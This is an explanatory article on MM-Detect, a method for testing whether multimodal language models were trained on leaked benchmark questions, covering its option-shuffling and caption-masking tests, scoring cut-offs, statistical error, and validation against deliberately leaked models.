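# MM-Detect: testing multimodal language models for leaked benchmark data

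## How benchmark data leaks into multimodal models, and why text-only checks miss it

MM-Detect tests whether a multimodal model (a language model that takes images as well as text) was trained on the questions that researchers later use to grade it. It makes a small change to each question, moving the correct answer to another position or rewording a caption, and measures how far the model's score falls. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Both Text and Images Leaked!* in November 2024, with results for eleven models. A revised version appeared in 2025 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. That November, Song, Lai and colleagues (2025) published the paper in Findings of EMNLP, the companion volume of a conference on language processing, with results for twelve models.

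A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. People use the score to estimate how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. That estimate is unreliable if the benchmark questions were in the training data, which can inflate the score substantially. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained two open models on questions from MMStar, one of the benchmarks in the table below. After three passes over the data, Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 62% to between 96% and 99%, depending on the training method, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B rose from 38% to between 51% and 54%. On versions of the same questions with edited images, both models did worse than before the extra training.

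### Where a leak can enter

Developers usually build a multimodal model in stages. They first train a language model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. They then connect it to an image encoder and train the combination on pictures with accompanying text, so that it learns to relate the two (alignment). Finally, they train it on questions about pictures paired with good answers (instruction tuning).

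Text pre-training data can include the wording of a benchmark question from any web page that copies it, with or without the answer key. Alignment data can include pictures together with their captions. Song and colleagues read the technical reports as showing that the developers of Qwen-VL-Chat used COCO captions, which come from another benchmark, directly at this stage. Instruction tuning is the most direct route for leaks because its examples already have the form of benchmark items. InternVL2's tuning data, for example, include the ScienceQA benchmark. When developers mix text and images from the start, a whole benchmark item can enter the training data in the first stage.

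*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) traced case and slide barcodes from a public cancer archive through the data used for pathology models. It found 92.3% to 100% case-level overlap between instruction-tuning sets and benchmarks. Case-level overlap means that the sets share patients, but not necessarily questions.

Song and colleagues define two kinds of contamination. A benchmark item (x, i, y) consists of text x, an image i and an answer y. D_pretrain is the text-only pre-training data, and D_vision is the multimodal training data.

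- **Unimodal contamination:** D_pretrain contains the text x, with or without its answer y.
- **Cross-modal contamination:** D_vision contains the text x together with its image i, again with or without y.

Suppose a benchmark item consists of a photograph of a shelf, the question "How many of the bottles are empty?", four options, and the answer "three". If a website lists the question and answer without the photograph, and a web crawl adds that page to the pre-training text, the contamination is unimodal. A model could then answer "three" without seeing the photograph. If someone converts the benchmark into instruction-tuning examples that include the photograph, question and answer, the contamination is cross-modal.

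Under both definitions, a leak need not include the answer, but an image that appears alone does not count. Both definitions apply to any part of a benchmark, including the training split that many benchmark makers publish for people to train on, so a "leak" is not always a breach of the rules. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of how to curate training data, instead counts a training sample as leakage only when both its image and its text substantially match a test item, which would exclude the teacher's website.

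### Exposure and memorisation

The 2025 preprint's abstract and the workshop abstract both define contamination as "unintentional memorization of benchmark data during model training". In the abstract that Song and colleagues finally published, contamination means that part or all of the benchmark is in the training set. The published abstract fits the formal definitions above better, because they concern only what developers trained the model on, not what it retained.

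The gap between the two is wide enough to matter. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote programming tasks with four options each, where only a private, made-up fact determined which option was right. No model could work the answer out, so accuracy without the fact sat at about 25%. Singh then trained small add-on sets of weights on those facts, with 32 repetitions of every training record. Accuracy rose to between 28% and 36%, which means that the models still got most of the tasks wrong. (Singh also ran the add-ons at reduced strength, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of an ordinary leak.)

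In an example closer to real practice, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs, into LLaVA's 665,000 training examples and trained a model for one pass. It scored 51.8% on the benchmark, against 52.1% for a model trained without the leaked data. The leak did not raise the score, though their image-editing test still detected a trace of it. They measure exposure as the number of copies of an item times the number of passes over the data, and they assume, with support from earlier work, that more exposure makes memorisation more likely.

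MM-Detect has no access to the training data, so it tests for a behavioural sign of memorisation, where a model answers an item correctly in its original form but incorrectly after a change that should not matter. It misses items that were in the training data but do not produce this sign.

### The five benchmarks

Song and colleagues used two multiple-choice benchmarks and three sets of captions.

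| Benchmark | What an item is | Sample used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceQA | A school science question with answer options | 2,000 from the training set, 1,340 from the test set |
| MMStar | A multiple-choice question that requires the picture | 1,000 from the validation set |
| COCO-Caption2017 | An everyday photograph with a caption | 1,000 from the validation set |
| NoCaps | A picture with a caption, chosen for objects that COCO captions lack | 1,000 from the validation set |
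| Vintage | A vintage artwork with a caption | 1,000 from the training set |

MM-Detect uses the validation sets of COCO and NoCaps because their test labels are not public. It includes MMStar and Vintage as recent benchmarks to compare with the older ones. The contrast is weaker for MMStar, because its makers assembled it in 2024 from earlier multimodal benchmarks, so its questions were already in circulation. They removed questions they found had leaked or that a model could answer without the picture, but their filter could have missed some leaks.

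### Four checks designed for text

Methods for detecting contamination in text-only models fall into roughly four groups, and Song and colleagues argue that all of them have problems when images are involved. They tested three of the four on LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open multimodal model, using 100 random samples from each dataset.

**Corpus search.** The most obvious check is to search the training data for the benchmark. Outsiders often can't, because developers tend to name their data sources without releasing the data. Even when the data are available, exact matching fails if developers cropped the pictures or reworded the questions before training. Looser image matching can flag pictures that are only similar. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) compared the pictures in SLAKE, a medical benchmark, with 1.85 million figures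 from medical papers. One image encoder found an extremely close neighbour for 19.8% of the SLAKE pictures, and a stricter encoder found one for 4.2%. Xu and colleagues inspected the 20 strictly flagged images and found that the matches showed the same type of scan from the same angle, but of different patients, with at most one doubtful case. Requiring the text to match as well removes many of these false alarms, but it doesn't address unimodal contamination. *20/20 Vision Language Models* acknowledges that its filter can't cover what the language model memorised earlier, in its own pre-training.

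**Token probabilities.** A model tends to assign high probability to text it has memorised. The usual summary is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model is completely certain of every token. LLaVA-1.5-13B had a perplexity of 1.45 on ScienceQA, 1.44 on MMStar, 1.75 on COCO and 1.82 on NoCaps. A perplexity of 1.45 means a typical probability of about 69% per token, which is very high. Song and colleagues attribute the low values to instruction tuning, which they say narrows the differences in probability that the check relies on. MMStar had the lowest perplexity of the four, although it was one of the two benchmarks they had picked for being recent.

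Masked-word checks hide a word in a benchmark sentence and ask the model to fill it in. When the model sees only text, correctly guessing an unlikely word is decent evidence of recall. But if the sentence comes with a picture of a bicycle, guessing "bicycle" is very little evidence because the picture can reveal the word, so the check should exaggerate contamination. The tested model filled in exactly the hidden word for 24% of the COCO captions and 22% of the NoCaps captions. MM-Detect's own caption test also hides words, but it compares the result with the result on a reworded caption.

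**Output similarity.** The last check compares a model's output with the benchmark's text, on the assumption that memorisation should make the two closely similar. The version tested, CDD (Contamination Detection via Output Distribution), gave a contamination score of 0% on both COCO and NoCaps. Song and colleagues attribute this to the altered and expanded data used in multimodal training, which makes a model's outputs differ from the benchmark's wording, so the check tends to miss leaks.

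All of these explanations are plausible, but the trial can't confirm them because it included neither a clean model nor one with a known leak for comparison. Whether 24% is a high rate of correct guesses depends on how often a model with no exposure to those captions would guess correctly. The 0% from CDD might also be correct, though there is some reason to doubt it because LLaVA-1.5's tuning data include question sets built on COCO photographs. The model was therefore probably exposed to the pictures, but this is little evidence that it saw the validation captions.

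Park and colleagues later ran the missing comparison by applying three text-based methods to LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, both as released and after training on the benchmarks for one to three passes. Shared likelihood tests whether a model assigns higher probability to the original text than to a shuffled version, and yields a p-value that should fall after a leak. Guided prompting has a language model judge how closely a completion matches the original item, and n-gram accuracy measures how often a model reproduces hidden answer options. Both scores should rise after a leak. The table gives the MMStar results for the released models and for copies after three passes of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small number of added weights.

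| Method | Expected after a leak | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, leaked | Qwen2-VL, clean | Qwen2-VL, leaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared likelihood (p-value) | Falls | 0.201 | 0.072 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Guided prompting (%) | Rises | 2.53 | 0.53 | 13.80 | 1.00 |
| N-gram accuracy (%) | Rises | 14.54 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 7.96 |

Guided prompting moved in the wrong direction for both models, and n-gram accuracy did so for one. Shared likelihood looks better, but with standard fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the p-value for LLaVA rose to 0.238. The p-value for the clean Qwen2-VL was 0.006, which most researchers would call a detection. That could be a false alarm, or the model could have already seen MMStar, because "clean" means only that Park and colleagues had not trained it on MMStar themselves.

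A medical audit by Xu and colleagues gives much stronger evidence against detectors based on token probabilities than the trial on LLaVA-1.5-13B, though it does not discredit all of them. Two detectors that compare these probabilities across models both seemed to find leakage. But they gave the same signals for BLIP-2, an older model without medical training that served as a control, so they had been responding to something other than exposure. A third method, which tests whether a model favours the published order of a dataset, did better. On a public copy of the benchmark OmniMedVQA, it flagged all five models under audit but not BLIP-2.

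The other response to leakage is to keep replacing the questions. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) describes an automated pipeline that does this for MMBench, an established multiple-choice benchmark. The pipeline gathers recent images, writes questions about them and checks the answers. Its first run produced 5,900 new items, and an update costs about $30 and takes one to two hours. In a manual check of samples, 96% of the answers were correct. Replacing questions does not help interpret scores that developers have already reported on older benchmarks.

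Liu and colleagues also measured how much the confidence of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, dropped when they paraphrased the questions. They present this drop as a proxy mainly sensitive to memorised text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.0118 for the old benchmark and 0.0060 for the new one, and both were statistically significant. They read the smaller figure as a weaker sign of memorisation. But models newer than Qwen2.5-VL wrote the new questions, so its training data cannot have contained them. Its confidence therefore dropped about half as much as on the old benchmark even though none of the new questions had leaked, which is a problem for any test that treats sensitivity to rewording as a sign of contamination.

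## Running the two tests and calculating the scores

MM-Detect uses only a model's answers, so anyone who can send the model pictures and questions can run it. Song and colleagues use the option order test for multiple-choice questions and the caption slot test for captions. Neither test covers open-ended questions, audio or video. Song and colleagues suspect that hiding words would also work on other benchmarks about the contents of pictures, but they did not try it.

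### The option order test

A model that memorised a question may have memorised where the correct answer stood in the list, so this test moves the answer.

1. Give the model the picture, the question and the options in their published order, and tell it to reply with the answer only.
2. Shuffle the options at random, making sure that the correct one lands in a different position.
3. In a new conversation, give the model the same picture and question with the shuffled options.
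4. Mark both replies by the content of the chosen option, because the correct letter has changed.

Take the question about how many bottles on a shelf are empty, where the correct answer is "three".

| Letter | Published order | Shuffled order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | two | four |
| B | **three** | two |
| C | four | five |
| D | five | **three** |

If a model counts the bottles correctly, it answers B the first time and D the second, whereas a model that has learned "the answer to this question is B" answers B both times. Its second answer is wrong because B then means "two".

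A model that had memorised the word "three" instead of the letter would get both versions right, and the test would miss the leak. A model that has never seen the question but tends to pick B when unsure would answer B twice, just as a model that had memorised the letter would. Because one item is very weak evidence either way, MM-Detect relies on totals over a thousand or more items.

The exact wording of the instructions doesn't seem to matter much. When Song and colleagues tried two other wordings for each test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the change in score between the original and altered items differed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

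### The caption slot test

Captions have no options to shuffle, so this test rewords them.

1. Translate the caption into Chinese and back into English with Google Translate (back-translation).
2. Run the Stanford POS Tagger, a program that labels each word's part of speech, on both captions, and list the nouns, adjectives and verbs.
3. In each caption, pick one of the listed words at random and replace its first occurrence with a placeholder. Skip captions that have no such words.
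4. Show the model the picture with the original caption and ask for the missing word. Do the same with the reworded caption in a new conversation.
5. Count a reply as correct only if it matches the hidden word exactly.

A model that saw the original caption in training may recall the missing word, but it probably never saw the reworded caption. Song and colleagues give the example of a picture that shows woods and a bike. If the model correctly fills in "woods" in the original caption, it may simply have looked at the picture. But if it then fails to fill in "bike" in the reworded caption, they take this as a possible sign that it had seen the original caption.

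This example also shows a weakness of the test, because the two captions hide different words. Step 3 makes a separate random choice for each caption. The invented caption "A man rides a bike through the woods" has four candidates, so the two versions would hide the same word only a quarter of the time, even if the translation changed nothing. The woods may fill most of the picture while the bike is small, which would make "woods" easier to guess than "bike". The model might also answer "bicycle", which counts as wrong. So a model that never saw the caption can easily get the first version right and the second one wrong.

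Over many captions, these random choices should favour each version about equally, adding noise to the totals but little bias. Translation could add bias if the reworded captions read less naturally or contain words that are harder to guess. Hiding the same word in both versions, whenever it survives translation, would remove the noise from the random choices but not any bias from translation.

Song and colleagues checked how much back-translation changes the captions, using SBERT to compare meaning and BLEU-4 to compare wording. SBERT turns each sentence into a vector and compares the directions of the two vectors, while BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words. Identical sentences score 1 on both measures.

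| Captions | SBERT (meaning) | BLEU-4 (wording) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 0.894 | 0.236 |
| NoCaps | 0.887 | 0.264 |
| Vintage | 0.914 | 0.441 |

They conclude that back-translation mostly keeps the meaning and changes the wording. That seems right on average, but they checked whole captions, and the test depends on single words. A caption can keep nearly all of its meaning while its hidden word becomes much harder to guess. The Vintage captions also kept more of their original wording than the others, so a model that had memorised them would still see more familiar text after back-translation. The same amount of memorisation might therefore produce a smaller drop on Vintage than on COCO.

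### The four figures and the cut-offs

Both tests yield the same four figures. Let |D| be the number of items, N the number the model answers correctly before the change, N′ the number it answers correctly afterwards, and X the number it answers correctly before and wrongly after. Then

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{N}{|D|},\qquad \mathrm{PCR}=\frac{N'}{|D|},\qquad \Delta=\mathrm{PCR}-\mathrm{CR},\qquad \Phi=\frac{X}{|D|}$$

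CR (correct rate), PCR (perturbed correct rate) and Φ are percentages of all items, and Δ is in percentage points. A negative Δ means the score fell.

Song and colleagues sort Δ into three levels of contamination, with cut-offs taken from models that they had deliberately trained on leaked data.

| Level | Multiple choice | Captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | −0.2 or lower | −1.1 or lower |
| Partial | −1.6 or lower | −2.4 or lower |
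| Severe | −2.9 or lower | −5.0 or lower |

The level depends on Δ alone. Φ is used to detect leaks that Δ could hide. If a model loses 50 correct answers on a 1,000-item test and gains 50 others, Δ is zero but Φ is 5%, and some of the lost items may have been in the training data. Song and colleagues treat a larger Φ as a sign that leaks of individual items are more likely.

Some of these cut-offs are very small. On the 1,340 ScienceQA test questions, a net loss of three correct answers is enough to count as "minor" contamination.

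### How much of Δ could be chance

Song and colleagues do not report a sampling error for Δ. The calculations below are not theirs, but they need only the published figures.

Call the number of items that go from right to wrong b, and the number that go from wrong to right c. Φ is b/|D| and Δ is (c − b)/|D|, so adding them gives the share of items gained:

$$\frac{c}{|D|}=\Phi+\Delta$$

McNemar's test needs only two right-or-wrong results for each item. It checks whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Items with the same result both times don't affect the outcome because they carry no information about a difference, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) uses the test in a similar setting, to see whether altering medical prompts changes how often all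 the respondents agree.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,000 questions from the ScienceQA training set, Song and colleagues report a CR of 70.3, a PCR of 65.0 and a Φ of 15.3. Δ is therefore −5.3, and the share gained is 15.3 − 5.3 = 10.0%. In numbers of questions (give or take one or two, because of rounding):

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Right before** | 1,100 | 306 | 1,406 |
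| **Wrong before** | 200 | 394 | 594 |
| **Total** | 1,300 | 700 | 2,000 |

The model lost 306 correct answers and gained 200, a net change of −106. The standard error of Δ and the test statistic are

$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{|D|}}\approx 1.1\ \text{points},\qquad z=\frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{-106}{\sqrt{506}}\approx-4.7$$

If shuffling made no difference on average, a z this far from zero would occur only about three times in a million. The 95% confidence interval for Δ runs from −7.5 to −3.1, and even −3.1 is beyond the cut-off for severe contamination. The drop is almost certainly real, but the test can't show whether memorisation caused it.

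Pairing the items makes the estimate more precise. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing when comparing two models on the same questions, and the same reasoning applies when comparing one model's answers to two versions of each question.

Memorising the published order can't explain the 200 gained answers, because the model got those questions wrong in that order. Something else must be changing its answers, and it probably also turns some correct answers into wrong ones. So a Φ of 15.3% doesn't mean that 15.3% of the questions had leaked.

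Most values of Δ are much closer to zero than this one. The next table gives the standard error when a model loses and gains equal numbers of answers, using values of Φ within the range Song and colleagues found for each type of benchmark. The last column gives the smallest drop that would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Sample | Assumed Φ | Standard error of Δ | Smallest significant drop |
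| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceQA training, 2,000 items | 5% | 0.7 | −1.4 |
| ScienceQA test, 1,340 items | 5% | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| MMStar, 1,000 items | 10% | 1.4 | −2.8 |
| A caption set, 1,000 items | 20% | 2.0 | −3.9 |

All of these drops are far larger than the cut-offs for minor contamination. On captions, even a drop in the lower part of the "partial" range could easily be due to chance. With a Φ of 5%, a Δ of −0.2 would need about 96,000 questions to reach significance, and all of ScienceQA has about 21,000. A "minor" label on a single model is therefore very weak evidence of contamination by itself.

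These results can look more certain than they are for two reasons. First, z is a poor approximation when few answers change, so an exact version of McNemar's test is better. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), eight of 20 items change in one direction and one changes in the other. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.039, about twice the value from z. Second, the formulas treat every item as independent. If several questions share a picture or a passage, the true standard error can be much larger than the formulas give. Miller found it was more than three times as large on one reading benchmark.

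### The released code

In *MM-Detect*, their official GitHub repository (under the account MLLM-Data-Contamination), Song, Lai and colleagues provide scripts that run both tests on the five benchmarks. The code requires Python 3.10 or later, Java for the tagger, and at least 16 GB of memory, though they recommend 32 GB or more and an Nvidia graphics card. Closed models also require an API key for paid access over the internet. To test another benchmark, users edit the dataset path in a script.

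The repository supports the twelve models in the published paper. The closed models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so testing a current one will probably require changing the code.

The translation step uses googletrans, a Python package that sends text to Google Translate. Some versions crash with newer versions of a networking package, but the README (the repository's instructions) lists a pair of versions that work together. Google can change its translations at any time, so it is sensible to save the reworded captions and reuse them for every model.

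The code saves its progress every ten items and keeps a list of failures. An item that fails in one version should be left out of both, or a technical fault will count as a lost answer.

### Temperature and the rerun control

The temperature setting is worth checking before running anything. It controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 the model always chooses the most probable one. The README's sample configuration sets it to 0.7, at which a model can answer the same question differently each time.

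Song and colleagues may not have used the sample setting of 0.7 for their published results. When they tested different wordings of the instructions, CR and PCR differed by at most 0.2 points between wordings, which suggests a less random setting. At 0.7, chance alone would probably have produced somewhat larger differences.

Randomness in a model's answers should not shift Δ on average, because gains and losses cancel out, but it makes Δ noisier and inflates Φ. If a model has probability p of answering an item correctly, the chance that it gets the item right once and then wrong on an identical second attempt is p(1 − p). Miller works through a case where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so p(1 − p) averages one sixth. Such a model would have a Φ of about 17% even if the questions were unchanged.

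*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a small real example. The model Opus 5 saw the same 18 flawed items twice and should have rejected all of them both times. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 items. It lost four correct rejections and gained three, and the four losses out of 18 items give a Φ of 22%.

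Setting the temperature to 0 reduces variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it. According to *M-GATE* (2026), the remaining variation is mostly limited to items where the model's top two answers are nearly tied. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. Some providers don't allow the setting. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 multimodal models and had to leave it out for Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models.

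Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study and can even increase the variance between items. For open models there is a better option in the option order test, which is to record the probability the model assigns to the correct letter instead of sampling an answer. For closed models, one can ask each version several times and average the results. McNemar's test no longer applies to averages, but Miller's paired formula does. With s and s′ as an item's average scores before and after the change,

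$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s'-s)}{|D|}}$$

The most useful addition to MM-Detect, at any temperature, is a control run that repeats the unchanged questions with the same settings, so that Φ can be calculated between the two unchanged runs. If Φ is 15% after shuffling and 10% on the rerun, shuffling accounts for only about 5 percentage points. The control run increases the number of queries by half. For captions, it should hide a newly chosen word in the original caption, because a new word is also chosen in the reworded version. The comparison then accounts for some words being harder to guess than others, as well as for randomness in the answers.

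Paruchuri and colleagues ran a control of this kind on two Gemini models, asking each question six times in the same order and six times in different orders. They measured instability as how often a model gave more than one answer. When they reordered the options of a text benchmark at temperature 0, about a quarter to a half of the instability also appeared when the order stayed the same. Across their option, passage and document tests, the extra instability from reordering shrank to less than half at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, because random variation in the answers increasingly masked it.

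## How well the tests detect known leaks

Song and colleagues tested MM-Detect on models they had deliberately trained on leaked data. They retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with a public training recipe, adding either the 1,340 ScienceQA test questions or 1,000 NoCaps captions to its instruction-tuning data. They inserted the leaked items early, midway or late, and trained a copy without them for comparison.

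| Leaked items inserted | Δ on ScienceQA | Δ on NoCaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean copy) | about 0 | −0.9 |
| Early | −3.4 | −5.5 |
| Midway | −2.1 | −3.4 |
| Late | −3.3 | −6.1 |
| Average of the three leaks | −2.9 | −5.0 |

Every leak produced a larger drop than the clean copy showed, so the tests do seem to respond to leaks of this kind.

The results don't show that timing matters. The released LLaVA-1.5-7B has a Φ of 10.5% on the ScienceQA test questions. If the leaked copies had a similar Φ, the standard error of each Δ is a little over 1 point, and the gap between −2.1 and −3.4 could easily be chance. The gap on NoCaps could also easily be chance, since the standard errors there are probably close to 2 points.

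Song and colleagues planted all of these leaks during instruction tuning. They did not plant a text-only leak in the pre-training data, which would have cost far more, so these results don't show how well the tests detect unimodal contamination.

### How much of the inflation Δ captures

A related experiment in the 2024 version of the paper lets readers compare Δ with the advantage a model gets from a leak. Song and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 2,000 ScienceQA training questions and 1,000 NoCaps captions, then tested it on the same items.

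| Items | Clean copy | Leaked copy | Gain from the leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceQA, published order | 61.8 | 72.9 | 11.1 |
| ScienceQA, shuffled | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.7 |
| NoCaps, original captions | 33.0 | 38.2 | 5.2 |
| NoCaps, reworded captions | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.7 |

The leak raised the model's ScienceQA score by 11.1 points, and shuffling the answer options left 6.7 points of that gain. The Δ of −5.0 therefore greatly understates the leak's effect. On NoCaps, rewording the captions removed almost the entire gain. These results come from only one leaked model, but they suggest that the caption slot test captures much more of a leak's effect than the option order test.

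Song and colleagues also varied the size of the leak by adding 10%, 50% or 100% of the 1,340 ScienceQA test questions. Δ became more negative with each step, as expected, but it fell by only 3.1 points between the smallest leak and the largest. Over that range, the score rose by 14.0 points on the original questions and by 10.9 on the shuffled ones, so shuffling removed less than a quarter of the gain.

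Some of the gain that remains after the answer options are reordered may be ordinary learning. When Song and colleagues trained a copy on the 2,000 ScienceQA training questions and tested it on the separate test set, it scored 64.3, against 61.4 for the clean copy. Reordering the options lowered its score by only 0.5 (Δ = −0.5). They treat the higher score as an unfair advantage, which is reasonable when the comparison is with a model that had no such training. But the copy had also become better at questions it had not seen, and the option order test correctly showed little memorisation of them.

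COCO is harder to test because LLaVA's tuning data already include the COCO training set. Song and colleagues therefore tuned one copy of the model without that set and compared it on validation captions with a copy tuned with it.

| Copy | Original captions | Reworded captions | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the COCO training set | 38.1 | 34.9 | −3.2 |
| Without it | 32.5 | 31.9 | −0.6 |

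A Δ of −3.2 counts as partial contamination, although neither copy had trained on the validation set. The most likely explanation is that the first copy had learned how COCO captions are usually phrased, and back-translation disrupts that phrasing. If so, the caption slot test can't distinguish a leak of the tested captions from legitimate training on the same benchmark's training set. Chance may also have contributed, because the released LLaVA-1.5-7B, built with the same recipe, had a Δ of only −0.6 on COCO.

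### Where the cut-offs come from

The limits for severe contamination, −2.9 for multiple choice and −5.0 for captions, are the averages of the fully leaked models in the first table. The multiple-choice limits for minor and partial contamination, −0.2 and −1.6, very probably come from the experiment with different leak sizes. They are 1.4 points apart, and Δ also fell by 1.4 points between the 10% and 50% leaks. Δ fell by another 1.7 between the 50% and 100% leaks, and subtracting 1.7 from −1.6 gives −3.3, the Δ for the late ScienceQA leak. The 2024 version of this experiment did not include captions, so it can't explain the caption limits for minor and partial contamination, −1.1 and −2.4.

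An average is a poor limit for "severe" because some of the models used to calculate it will usually fall short of it. The midway ScienceQA copy had trained on every test question but still rates only "partial", as does the midway NoCaps copy. The lowest limit can flag a clean model. In the 2024 experiment, the copy that Song and colleagues had left clean had a Δ of −0.6 on the ScienceQA training questions, which now counts as minor contamination.

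I worry more about applying this scale to other models, because it is based on a single model with 7 billion parameters.

 

When Park and colleagues leaked MMStar to two 7B models, Qwen2-VL gained far more than LLaVA did. If two models of the same size retain such different amounts of leaked data, a Δ of −2.9 is unlikely to mean the same thing in a much larger closed model.

### Leaks that developers have documented

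Planted leaks are convenient, but released models whose training data is known to overlap with a benchmark are closer to MM-Detect's intended use. Song and colleagues identified these overlaps from the developers' technical reports. The table lists the clearest cases.

| Model | Benchmark | Δ | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2 | ScienceQA, training set | −0.3 | Minor |
| InternVL2 | ScienceQA, test set | +0.8 | None |
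| InternVL2 | COCO | −1.4 | Minor |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | COCO | −1.9 | Minor |

InternVL2 answered about 94% of the ScienceQA training questions correctly in either option order. With a Φ of 2.0%, the standard error of its Δ is about 0.4 points, so −0.3 is indistinguishable from zero. The option order test in effect missed a documented overlap. The +0.8 on the test set may be correct, because the developers probably used the training set, though the overlap record doesn't show which part of ScienceQA they used.

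Both COCO results are in the direction expected from a leak, but neither is large enough to rule out chance on 1,000 captions. They are also smaller in magnitude than the −3.2 from the retrained LLaVA copy that was exposed to only the COCO training set.

Song and colleagues find that models with a documented or possible overlap typically show contamination. But the size of Δ, the change in score, doesn't correspond to how well the overlap is documented. On NoCaps, they list a documented overlap for InternVL2 and Qwen-VL-Chat, whose scores fell by 1.8 and 1.4 points. They list only a possible overlap for Idefics2 and Phi-3-Vision, whose scores fell by 5.1 and 3.6. Phi-3-Vision's overlap is considered possible because its training data and NoCaps both draw on Open Images, a large photo collection. VILA also has a possible overlap, but its score rose by 1.4.

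### Why the option order test misses leaks

The test can miss a leak for at least three reasons. A model may remember the content of the correct answer instead of its position. Developers may shuffle the options during training, which leaves no fixed order to memorise. Or a model may learn enough from the leaked questions to solve them in any order. Song and colleagues acknowledge the last two causes but don't include the first in their stated limitations.

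That omission matters because there is fairly direct evidence for what was left out. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Park and colleagues tested models they had deliberately trained on leaked benchmark data. They used CircularEval, which rotates the answer options through several positions and counts a question as correct only if the model gets every rotation right. The table shows how far each model's MMStar score fell under this rule.

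| Model and training method | Clean | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA, LoRA | −11.7 | −23.4 | −5.1 | +1.2 |
| LLaVA, standard | −11.7 | −16.0 | −26.1 | −28.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, LoRA | −6.1 | −23.4 | −38.6 | −40.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, standard | −6.1 | −7.3 | −6.1 | −6.3 |

After one pass with LoRA, LLaVA seems to depend heavily on the published order. After three passes the dependence is gone, which makes the leak harder to detect, although LLaVA's ordinary score of 54.3% is still far above the clean model's 37.8%.

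These figures also limit what the option order test could have found. A model's score on any single rotation can't be lower than its CircularEval score, which counts only the questions it gets right in every rotation. The LLaVA copy scored 55.6% on CircularEval after three passes of LoRA, so its Δ would be at least +1.2. MM-Detect shuffles the options at random instead of rotating them, but it would very probably have missed this leak too.

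The +1.2 is odd. If the published order is one of the rotations, a stricter rule can't raise the score, so the two runs must have differed in some way. CircularEval also did better on RealWorldQA, where it flagged every leaked copy of LLaVA in the comparison.

### The case against option shuffling

Park and colleagues judge detection methods by three requirements:

- **Practicality:** the method needs only a model's answers, and no clean model for comparison.
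- **Reliability:** it detects leaks whichever way the developers fine-tuned the model.
- **Consistency:** its signal grows with the number of times the model saw the data.

They say that option shuffling, as Song and colleagues use it, fails all three, but their preprint gives no results for MM-Detect to support this. It describes the method as "image masking and option shuffling", but MM-Detect hides words in captions and doesn't alter the images. They doubt such methods partly because visual artefacts could cause the drops, but that reason can't apply to a test that only reorders text.

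The verdict on practicality looks wrong to me as a description of how MM-Detect runs.

 

MM-Detect needs only a model's answers, and its cut-offs are fixed in advance. CircularEval needs a clean model for comparison, because its stricter rule lowers even clean LLaVA's score by 11.7 points, but a single shuffle has no such built-in penalty. The doubts about reliability and consistency are better founded, because in the CircularEval results the same benchmark and number of passes gave opposite signals depending on the training method. When Song and colleagues planted leaks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Δ grew with the share of questions leaked, but they did not vary the training method or the number of passes.

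### Editing the picture instead

Park and colleagues propose changing the image so that a different option becomes correct. In one example, the question asks for the speed limit on a road, and the sign is edited from 35 to 45. A model that reads the sign changes its answer, while a model that memorised the original answer repeats it. This method detects memorisation of the answer's content as well as its position among the options.

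1. Pick one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer.
2. Have a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) write a detailed description of a picture that fits the new answer, given the question and both answers.
3. Generate that picture with an image model called Flux, using a tool called ControlNet to keep the outlines of the original scene.
4. Discard any picture that doesn't give the question one clear answer.
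5. Compare the model's scores on the original and edited versions, and flag any drop.

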